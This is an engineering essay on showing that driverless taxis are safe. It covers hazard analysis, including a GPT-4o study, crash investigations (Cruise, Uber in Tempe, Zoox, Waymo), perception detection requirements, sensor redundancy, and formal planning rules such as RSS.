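Filling in hundreds of rows is tedious, and several groups have had language models do it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones, the control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then judged the output:

| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
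|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The paper cites earlier studies that found about half of the output correct, or less. The improvement may come partly from giving the model a picture of the whole system, whereas an earlier study supplied one command at a time.

The 98% for loss scenarios looks too high, however. The prompt also contained hazards from other handbook examples that were unrelated to aircraft brakes, such as a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting data. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 were linked to these unrelated hazards, yet the judges marked all 22 as correct and useful. The model may also have seen the brake example in training, because the handbook is public.

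More seriously, the study measured how many of the model's suggestions were good, not how many hazards it missed. An engineer can delete a useless row in seconds, but nothing in the list shows that a row is missing. Newer models would probably score higher on the same test, but it still would not measure missed hazards. For now, it makes sense to use the model as an extra analyst, with the engineers writing their own list first, so that the model's list does not steer their thinking, and then looking at what it adds.

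### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman crossing ahead of them against the signal cleared the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, the taxi started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

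These details come from the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with a California regulator, along with a law firm's report on Cruise's dealings with the authorities.

The taxi's software selected its response to a collision based on what the car had hit, where and how hard. The right response here was an emergency stop, after which the car stays put. The software located the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. But the woman was so low and so close that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the tracking data placed her beside the car. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and selected the milder response, a stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software ruled out stopping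 there and the car drove on.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed this choice, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. A safeguard against faults ended the dragging. The woman's body held back a rear wheel, the mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a degraded mode, and it stopped. Without that safeguard, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

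Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, puts more of the blame on the taxi, which kept accelerating even though it had data on the converging paths of the woman and the Nissan. Once she had landed in its lane, the taxi could have avoided her only by braking at that instant, so it would have had a better chance if it had slowed down earlier. Exponent and Koopman both fault the taxi's second movement. Exponent writes that an alert driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

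A HARA was poorly suited to finding this hazard, since nothing had malfunctioned. Even if the analysts had listed the second movement, they might have given it only the ASIL A in the table above, because the situation is so rare. With STPA, analysts find the hazard directly. The second entry in the column for pulling over is "the taxi pulls over with a person underneath it", and they can write that without foreseeing that a Nissan would throw a woman across a lane. Cruise's chief executive called the collision an "edge case", which is fair for that chain of events, but a fallen cyclist or a child could end up under the car in many other ways.

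Cruise's engineers had probably thought of the hazard, because their software already had a response that keeps the car in place. If so, the gap was in the loss scenarios, which did not cover the software getting the location of the impact wrong. A SOTIF search could have found a cause of that error, since a person lying close to the bumper, where the lidar cannot see, is a triggering condition. This is an inference, because neither firm reviewed Cruise's safety process and the public record does not show what was on its hazard list. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, did require it to show what it had changed in its hazard analysis for pedestrians and similar road users.

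The pull-over was meant as a safety measure, a minimal risk manoeuvre of the kind regulators require. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for taxis that blocked streets, which may have made pulling over seem attractive. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. Cruise's remote staff had video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging the woman.

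Road testing would probably not have revealed the problem. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 systems, estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven just over five million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5% and 39%. To rule out even the higher rate with 95% confidence, Cruise would have needed to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision, which is far more work than filling in a row of a hazard table.

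### Judging whether the list is complete

A reviewer can start by checking the hazard list against the inputs used to make it. Every command in the control structure should have an entry in each of the four rows, or a stated reason why a row is empty. The analysts should have considered every sensor under every condition the domain permits. Each hazard should lead to a requirement, and each requirement should lead to a test. The reviewer should also check who took part, because a team without anyone from remote operations is unlikely to know how long staff take to connect after a crash.

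A list can pass all these checks and still omit a deadly hazard. Arab and colleagues report that their combined method covered 100% of hazards, unsafe control actions and test conditions, compared with 1% or less for traditional methods. But they measured coverage against hazards and ranges they had defined themselves, and by that measure even a list of three hazards can reach 100%.

Evidence from outside the list is a better test of whether it is complete. A second team can analyse the same taxi without seeing the first team's work, and the reviewer can count the serious hazards that only the second team found. The reviewer can also take other companies' crashes and check whether the list already contained the hazard before each crash. If the test fleet's logs still record new triggering conditions every week, the list is not finished, and statisticians can use the rate of new finds to estimate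 how much remains unseen.

None of this shows how many hazards remain unidentified. Two teams with the same training may miss the same hazards. Testing may stop turning up new hazards because few are left, or because the cars keep driving the same streets. If the control diagram omits something, such as a firefighter who needs to move the taxi, the analysis table will have no rows for it. A reviewer can therefore find gaps in a list but can't prove that it is complete.

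For this reason the taxi also needs safe responses that do not depend on the list. A rule to stay still after any impact until someone has checked around and under the car would have protected the woman in San Francisco, whether or not anyone had foreseen how she ended up under it. This rule creates its own hazards, for instance when the taxi has stopped on a railway crossing, and the analysts have to add those to the list.

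## Showing that perception is good enough

A hazard such as "the taxi does not brake for a person in its path" is too vague for perception engineers to test. They need to know how far away the system must detect the person and how often it may fail to do so. They can derive both from the hazard, using a few assumptions about speed, braking and traffic.

### From the hazard to a detection distance

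Suppose the taxi is travelling at speed v, a delay t passes between the person coming into view and the brakes taking hold, and the brakes then slow the car at a rate a. To stop in time, the taxi needs a clear view of the person from a distance of at least

d = vt + v² / 2a

With a delay of half a second, the distances are:

| Speed | Dry road, hard braking (8 m/s²) | Wet road (5 m/s²) | Gentle braking (4 m/s²) |
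|---|---|---|---|
| 23 mph | 12 m | 16 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 18 m | 25 m | 29 m |
| 45 mph | 35 m | 51 m | 61 m |

The half second has to cover everything from capturing the image to building up brake pressure. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) assumes 0.3 seconds for the same steps, which would take 2.7 metres off each figure for 30 mph. The choice of column matters more, because using the dry-road figures in effect removes wet roads from the operating domain.

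If a van hides a child until the taxi is 12 metres away, better perception cannot detect the child at 18 metres. The detection requirement is therefore valid only at a specified speed, and the planner has to keep to that speed.

### From miles to encounters

The example taxi's target was one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. Suppose the engineers allot a tenth of that risk to injuries caused by detecting people too late, which allows one such injury per 15 million miles. If the taxi has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles, and every late detection injures someone, it can detect the pedestrian too late in at most one encounter in 15,000. These inputs are invented, and a real team would have to defend each of them.

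Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, uses the same method for a camera that recognises stop signs. The analysis derives the permitted chance of missing a sign from the permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles and the number of signs the vehicle will meet. The camera then has to detect a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

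### From encounters to frames

A camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, so one missed frame need not matter. Say an adult at the kerb is visible from 34 metres and the taxi must have confirmed the detection by 18 metres. At 30 mph it covers those 16 metres in 1.2 seconds, which gives 12 frames at ten frames a second. If the software treats the person as real after six detections, the encounter fails when seven or more frames miss. With a chance p of missing in each frame, and misses that are independent of each other,

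P(missed encounter) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12

For p = 0.1, the result is about one in 20,000, which meets the target. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, developed this method at NASA for a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs during taxiing. The system could just meet Pai's target of two missed signs in 10,000 with a per-frame miss rate of 12.4%, so Pai set the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

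So a detector that misses a person in one frame out of ten could pass, but not for the child behind the van. At ten frames a second, six detections take at least half a second, so the whole delay is used up before the brakes receive a command. If the software instead acts on two detections out of three, meeting the same target of one in 15,000 requires a per-frame miss rate of about 0.5% rather than 10%.

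### Why misses come in runs

The calculation for the adult at the kerb also depends on successive frames being independent, which they are not. A tenth of a second later, the light, the background and the person's coat are nearly the same, so whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the next.

Two detectors that both miss 10% of frames can fail at very different rates, and an average over frames cannot distinguish them. One misses frames at random and fails in one encounter in 20,000. The other misses every frame in 1% of encounters, perhaps those with a low sun, and about 9% of frames in the rest. It therefore fails in at least one encounter in 100, about 200 times as often.

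In one recorded drive, Kaul and colleagues found that a detector missed a car directly ahead for 38 frames in a row. If misses were independent, even a detector that missed the car in half of all frames would produce such a run only once in about 275 billion sequences of that length. The scoring may partly explain this run, since they count a car as missed if the detector places it more than two metres from its true position. But a detector that keeps misplacing a car is also making correlated errors.

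Engineers can avoid the assumption by counting whole encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the taxi fails in fewer than one in 15,000 encounters, they need about 45,000 different encounters without a failure, and extra frames of the same pedestrian do not add to that count. They can also limit the number of consecutive misses allowed. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. A test report for that system should therefore include the longest run of misses as well as the share of frames missed.

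### Which errors matter

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision, which combines the share of detections that are real with the share of real objects detected, and averages the result over object types. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead. Hawkins combines the limits on missed signs, false detections and position errors into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and notes that the developer must justify the threshold. It would be hard to justify, because a detector can make up for missed signs with very accurate positions. Keeping the three limits separate seems safer.

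Kaul and colleagues instead weight each error by the driving it would demand. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the vehicle would have needed at any moment while the miss lasted. For a stationary object at distance R the formula is

a = v² / 2(R − vt)

At 30 mph and with an assumed delay of 0.3 seconds, a car must brake at 3.5 m/s² to stop before reaching a person first detected 30 metres away. That is firm but unremarkable braking. The required rate rises to 5.6 m/s² if the person is first detected at 20 metres, and at 12 metres it exceeds 10 m/s², the assumed limit for a car. For a phantom, a detection with nothing there, the measure is the total speed the vehicle would lose by braking for it.

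They tried this on three detectors and two public collections of recorded drives. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for concern. The results for cars in one of the collections, nuScenes, were:

| Detector | Missed cars | Misses needing at least 4 m/s² | Phantom cars | Total needless speed loss (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
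| CenterPoint (lidar) | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion (lidar and cameras) | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but they didn't last as long and would have slowed the vehicle by a third less. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms and the most dangerous misses. This ranking might change at other settings, because the researchers used the same confidence cut-off for all three detectors, although each calculates confidence differently.

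The weights are still crude because the method does not account for lane positions. About 90% of the severe misses of cars were off the vehicle's path, half of them by more than 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying a system. They tested only cars and trucks, so the results provide little evidence about detecting children. An older approach runs the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how far the two plans differ. This measures the effect on driving more directly, but if the planner ignores an important object, failing to detect that object will look harmless.

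### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian without a history

On 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when the car was more than 100 metres away. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report, reconstructs what the software made of her:

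| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
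| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

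When the software detected the danger, the pedestrian was about 22 metres away. The car was travelling at 43 mph and needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking its software allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second, a feature Uber had added because it was worried about hard stops for false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

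The system would have scored well on a test that covered only whether it detected something at the pedestrian's position. The requirement has to cover the position, speed and continuous track that the planner needs, even while the classification is uncertain. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the revised system classified her correctly at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

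Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. The weakness had therefore probably appeared in the logs long before the crash, and a search for tracked objects whose classification kept changing could have revealed it.

### Data that cover the operating domain

A network learns what people look like from labelled examples, so it can fail to recognise people unlike those in the examples. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the older safety standards to machine learning. It covers safety requirements, datasets, testing and monitoring in use, and treats a dataset almost like a component, with its own requirements, safety analysis, verification and maintenance. The developer has to produce an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

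Hawkins shows how this works for the stop signs. The data must be relevant (images like those from the vehicle's own camera), accurate (correct labels), balanced (enough examples of rare signs) and complete (every workable combination of conditions). The available set had about 52,000 images from German roads, but the car was meant for Britain, so the team removed signs that are not used in Britain. The set also had too few images with heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones.

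Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve. The example distinguishes four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations for each of the 43 types of sign in the set, or about 74,000 in total, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations, such as strong glare in thick fog, hardly occur, but most of the others would still have one image or none, and some of the images have to be kept for testing. In practice a team covers each condition on its own, most pairs of conditions, and the larger combinations that the hazard analysis singled out.

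Engineers then need to report results by condition. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, proposes a protocol that uses simple measurements to sort pedestrian images into groups such as night, glare, motion blur, dense crowds, small or distant people, and people partly hidden by vehicles. For example, average brightness identifies night images, and an overlap between the outlines of a person and a vehicle suggests that one partly hides the other. The sorting takes little enough work to repeat for every software release. But if labellers overlooked a half-hidden child, that child is missing from both the group and the score, so someone has to check the labels in the hard groups with particular care.

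### Rain, fog, glare and dirty sensors

Robustness tests worsen the conditions step by step until performance falls below the requirement. In the stop sign example, Hawkins adds artificial haze to the test images, and the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. This does not yet show that the camera meets the stated aim of doing no worse in fog than a competent human driver. The setting describes an image filter, so someone still has to work out how many metres of visibility it corresponds to and how far a person can see in the same fog.

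Image filters also leave out some physical effects. Real rain, for example, puts drops on the lens, makes the road reflective and sends back stray lidar echoes. Testers therefore repeat a sample of the conditions on a closed course with real water, fog machines and lamps. They also deliberately impair the sensors by smearing mud on a lens, knocking a camera slightly out of line or cutting off a data feed. In each case, the taxi must either still meet the detection requirement or detect that it does not and respond safely.

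Partial obstruction can impair perception as much as bad weather. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a road test at 25 mph in which a person partly blocked a stop sign. The car needed 19 metres to stop, but the system did not confidently detect the sign until the car was closer than that.

### Unfamiliar objects and altered signs

No dataset contains everything that can end up on a road. A detector trained on a fixed list of classes may misclassify a child in a carnival costume or miss the child entirely. Engineers can test for this by removing a class from the training data, such as people in wheelchairs, and checking whether the system still registers an obstacle. Lidar helps because it detects solid objects without having to identify them. The system also has to predict where an unknown object is going, as the "other" label in the Tempe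 crash showed.

Someone may also alter a sign on purpose. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier identified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. That classifier processed one cropped image at a time. A taxi that also has a map of stop signs and tracks the cross traffic would be harder to fool, although a map does not help with a temporary sign at roadworks. Testers should therefore attack the complete vehicle and check whether it stops.

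### Two sensors and what they share

No single sensor is likely to meet the strictest requirements, so most developers combine several. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian encounter in 10,000, and the taxi brakes if either detects the person. If their misses were independent, both would fail in one encounter in 100 million. If a share β of the misses has a common cause, then for a miss rate p the joint rate is

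βp + (1 − β)²p²

| Each sensor misses | Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 10 million |

If just 1% of misses have a common cause, the two sensors together miss objects about a hundred times more often than multiplying their separate miss rates suggests. A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly change the result, so it is more useful to find out what the sensors share. A parked van blocks both the camera and the lidar, and thick smoke or a splash of mud can too. The sensors may also depend on the same power supply, clock or mounting. Two networks trained on the same labels can miss the same objects, even if one processes images and the other laser echoes.

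Redundancy that reduces misses also increases false alarms. If the taxi brakes whenever either sensor reports a person, it brakes for the false alarms of both. If it waits until both agree, false alarms become rare, but it misses about two people in 10,000, compared with one for a single sensor. Many systems weigh the evidence from all sensors together, which makes it harder to tell how far the sensors still act as independent checks. A separate channel with its own sensing, like Zoox's collision checker, preserves more of that independence.

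Engineers test whether the camera and lidar fail independently by collecting the camera's misses and checking how often the lidar missed the same person. They need a reliable record of who was there, usually from human labellers who can look at later frames. If the lidar detected the person in all of 300 camera misses, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of the people the camera misses. But if the camera misses one person in 10,000, collecting 300 misses takes three million encounters, as many as it would take to show directly that both sensors miss the same person less than once in a million encounters. On a closed course, engineers can produce camera misses much faster, for example by pointing a bright lamp at the lens, but only for causes they have already thought of. They therefore also need to analyse what the sensors have in common, including power cables.

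Uber's modified Volvo in the Tempe crash came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could have served as a second channel. Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, its braking avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber then changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together.

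### Relying mainly on cameras

Tesla, which began removing radar from its cars in 2021, is the best-known advocate of driving with cameras alone. Cameras are cheap, they capture signs and brake lights, and their images are detailed enough for a person to drive by. A company that sells many cars with the same cameras can also record more rare situations than a small taxi fleet can. And with only one kind of sensor, the software doesn't have to resolve conflicts between different kinds.

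The main argument against relying on cameras alone is that they can all fail for the same reason. Darkness, glare and fog affect every camera on the car, and one neural network usually interprets all the images. Cameras also have to infer distance, whereas lidar and radar measure it. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver assistance software after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. These crashes are a warning sign, but the cars had drivers who were supposed to be watching, and a crash rate can't be calculated without the mileage.

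Cameras alone may still be good enough, but a developer who relies on them has to show that they meet the whole requirement, in bad light as well as good, without help from a sensor that works on different physics. For a driverless taxi, adding lidar and radar currently seems the easier way to build a convincing case, provided the developer also examines which causes of failure they share with the cameras.

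### Noticing poor perception on the road

Testing cannot cover everything, so the taxi also has to check its perception while driving. The simplest checks are on the input. In Hawkins's example, software rejects images that are too dark or noisy or have dead pixels before they reach the network, and the vehicle can then switch to a safe state.

Other methods estimate how far to trust the network's output. One is to run several networks and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but this fails when they all make the same mistake. In the tests with the half-hidden stop sign, the predictions at first largely agreed that there was no sign. Engineers should therefore check the estimates against real outcomes. Among detections given 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct, at night as well as by day. Even a well-calibrated score applies only to objects the system has detected, so it gives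 no warning of a person the system failed to detect.

A detector for unfamiliar input compares the current image, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data. It could flag a costume or smoke without having a class for either, but it can also raise false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average at ten frames a second. Engineers can require several alarms in a row, but that delays the response, and some false alarms would still get through because one cause often produces several.

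Whatever the method, the warning has to change how the taxi drives. If the sensors can reliably detect a person only up to a distance R, the stopping formula gives the highest safe speed:

v = a (√(t² + 2R/a) − t)

With hard braking and a delay of half a second, a range of 30 metres allows a speed of 41 mph, and 15 metres allows 27 mph. The taxi therefore has to estimate this range correctly. An empty patch on the sensor display can mean a clear road or a sensor that receives nothing. If the software mistakes the second for the first, the taxi will keep its speed when it should slow down.

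### The smoke in Las Vegas

The Zoox robotaxi that drove into a fire scene on 20 June 2026 may have had this kind of problem, although the company's recall filing with NHTSA does not explain the cause in detail. According to the filing, nobody had yet closed off the scene with cones when the car entered. After stopping, the car reversed with guidance from remote staff, and firefighters put out cones that blocked two of the three lanes.

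Smoke is difficult for a perception system built around objects. It has no fixed outline and can hide people and hoses, but a car can drive through it, so software that checks only for obstacles may not stop. A requirement based on visible distance would have covered smoke without naming it. The cones would have been objects the software could recognise and respond to, but emergency scenes rarely have cones in the first few minutes.

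The affected software had been on the road since 23 April. Zoox informed the regulator five days after the incident, added a temporary measure to keep its cars away from active fires, and filed the recall on 8 July. The Star's *Zoox recalls robotaxis after incident at smoky scene of fire* (2026) reports that Zoox released a software update for its whole fleet. According to The Next Web, this was Zoox's fourth software recall in about 13 months. The problem also went beyond Zoox. A week before the recall became public, the top US car safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

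Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records. Testing the repair through road driving would be slow. To show with 95% confidence that such events now happen less than once in three million miles, roughly the distance Zoox had driven, the fleet would have to drive nine million miles without another. Staged tests are more practical, and Zoox's safety framework, in the version CleanTechnica reprinted, already provides for closed-course tests of scenes that are hard to perceive, rare in driving logs and difficult to simulate accurately. For this repair, the tests should include smoke of different densities, with and without fire engines and cones. They should also include steam and dust, because the updated software might recognise only smoke at fires.

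## Showing that planning is safe

Engineers can test a detector on recordings, because a recorded pedestrian walks the same way whatever the detector reports. Recordings are much less useful for testing planning. If the taxi edges forward at a junction, another driver may brake or a pedestrian may step back, and the recording contains neither reaction. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) gave this as one reason to prove mathematically that a planner's rules are safe instead of relying on test miles. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems.

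### Proving a following distance safe

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash and leaves room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop others from driving into it.

Its best-known rule sets the gap to the car ahead. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the taxi speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes only as hard as a set minimum. To avoid a collision even then, the gap must be at least

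d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v is the taxi's speed, u the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time, a the taxi's greatest acceleration, b the weakest braking it will apply and c the hardest braking of the car ahead. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response takes 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b is 4 and c is 8 m/s². The gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which the taxi covers in two seconds. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

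| Assumptions | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Taxi always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |

If a sports car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² and the taxi has allowed for only 8 m/s², the taxi can hit it while obeying the rule. More cautious assumptions prevent this, but they require a longer gap, which other drivers will cut into. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want driving that is assertive enough not to block traffic, and they leave the values to discussion with regulators.

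The formula also has a machine-checked proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that cars following the rule do not collide in the direction of travel. The paper then turns the proven model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, and compares it with simulated driving.

A proof like this covers every case within its assumptions, however rare. It still holds after a software update if the new planner follows the rule. But it assumes the taxi's measurements are correct. If perception places the car ahead five metres too far away, the taxi follows five metres too closely. Engineers can add a margin for measurement errors of known size, but a margin doesn't help if the sensors miss a car. RSS is also about who causes a crash, so a taxi could satisfy it and still hit someone whom a more careful driver would have avoided.

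### Computing everywhere a person could get to

For junctions, crossings and parked vans, engineers can use reachability analysis, which computes every place that other road users could get to in the next few seconds. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) mentions a model for pedestrians that limits their speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). With a limit on speed alone, someone who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 1.5 metres of where they are now after half a second, and within 3 metres after a second. The planner works out this area for each person at each moment, and checks that the taxi's path never overlaps with one.

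These areas soon cover a busy street, so hardly any long plan would pass. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) therefore lets the vehicle follow an optimistic plan as long as, after the next step, it will still have a fallback, such as braking to a stop, that avoids everywhere others could be. Otherwise, the vehicle carries out the fallback it computed one step earlier. A vehicle that starts in a safe state then always has a safe way out, provided the computed areas include everywhere others could actually go. The fallback must also end in a state that stays safe. *SanDRA* (2025), which applies such checks to a language model's driving decisions, gives the example of a highway car that ends up following traffic under a proven cruise controller.

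Both methods use traffic rules to limit where others could go, because otherwise they would have to allow for any oncoming car swerving into the taxi's lane. A child who runs across the middle of a block may be breaking those rules. If the analysts assume that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, much as Uber's designers did before the Tempe crash, the computed area leaves out the child's path, and the taxi can hit the child even though the proof is valid.

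Computing time is another limit. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) treats exact checks as too slow for a vehicle to run in complex traffic, and proposes using a neural network to speed up approximate checks. An approximation that only enlarges the areas is safe, though it makes the taxi brake needlessly. A learned approximation might also shrink them, so the guarantee still holds only if someone can bound its error.

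### Slowing down before anyone is visible

For the child behind the van, the planner has to act on a person it cannot detect. Assume a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², slightly weaker than the hard stop in the earlier examples:

| Approach speed | Distance needed to stop | Result if the child appears 12 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 19.5 m | The taxi hits the child at about 23 mph |
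| 20 mph | 10 m | The taxi stops with about 2 metres to spare |

Even with no delay, the faster car would need almost 13 metres. To slow from 30 to 20 mph at a comfortable 2 m/s², the taxi has to start about 25 metres before the point where 20 mph is required.

Even 20 mph gives no guarantee, since the child could step out when the taxi is only eight metres away. Let T be the time the child needs to run from the van's edge into the taxi's path. If the taxi is very close, its front passes before the child gets there. If it is far enough away, it can stop. For one of these to hold wherever the taxi is, the distance it covers in time T must be at least its stopping distance:

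vT ≥ vt + v² / 2a, so v ≤ 2a(T − t)

If the taxi passes 1.5 metres from the van and the child runs at 3 m/s, T is half a second, the same as the taxi's delay, so no speed is low enough. With 3 metres of clearance, T is one second and the limit is 7 m/s, or 16 mph, so moving over can help as much as slowing down. On a narrow street with parked vans on both sides, the developer must either accept some residual risk or make the taxi drive very slowly.

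The Santa Monica collision of January 2026 raises the same issue. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a nine-year-old girl getting out of a car in a queue and running between it and the SUV in front. NHTSA had first reported that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone.

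Waymo said, in a statement quoted by Education Week, that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge. If so, any shortcoming was in the choice of speed. Under the same braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph gives 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph gives 15² = 225. So if Waymo's figures are right, the same braking from 15 mph would probably have stopped the car just short of her. The car was within the speed limit, but in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether it "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. A planner can meet that standard only if it slows the car in response to such clues before a child appears.

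### Turning traffic law into tests

A taxi that avoids every collision can still drive illegally. Legislators write traffic laws for people, who fill in what the text leaves open, whereas software needs measurable terms. Texas law, for example, requires drivers approaching a school bus that displays its stop signals to stop and remain stopped. An engineer could write this as:

- **When it applies:** a school bus is stationary on the same roadway, with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
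- **What the taxi must do:** come to a halt before it reaches the bus.
- **For how long:** the taxi's speed stays at zero until the lights are off and the arm is in.

Someone with legal knowledge has to decide how far from the bus "approaching" begins, and whether the duty applies across a median. The engineers then vary the position of the bus, the light and the traffic, and check all three lines in each run. If they checked only whether the taxi stops, a taxi that stops and then drives on would pass.

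Rules can also conflict. A double-parked lorry may leave no way past except over a solid line, and cones may close a lane that the map shows as open. The developer has to rank the rules and test situations where obeying one means breaking another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expresses RSS in a formal logic of obligations and permissions, which lets others derive what the rules imply and look for contradictions. It does not attempt general traffic law, which has many more exceptions. According to CleanTechnica, Zoox tracks compliance with the rules of the road separately from its estimated crash rate.

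### A second system with a veto

A complicated planner is hard to verify, so a developer can add a simpler system that checks each planned path and overrides any that looks dangerous. Zoox's checker has its own perception and algorithms. If it used the planner's list of objects instead, it would approve a path through a pedestrian missing from that list. A simple checker can use rules that engineers have proved, such as the RSS distance, even if nobody can prove anything about the planner.

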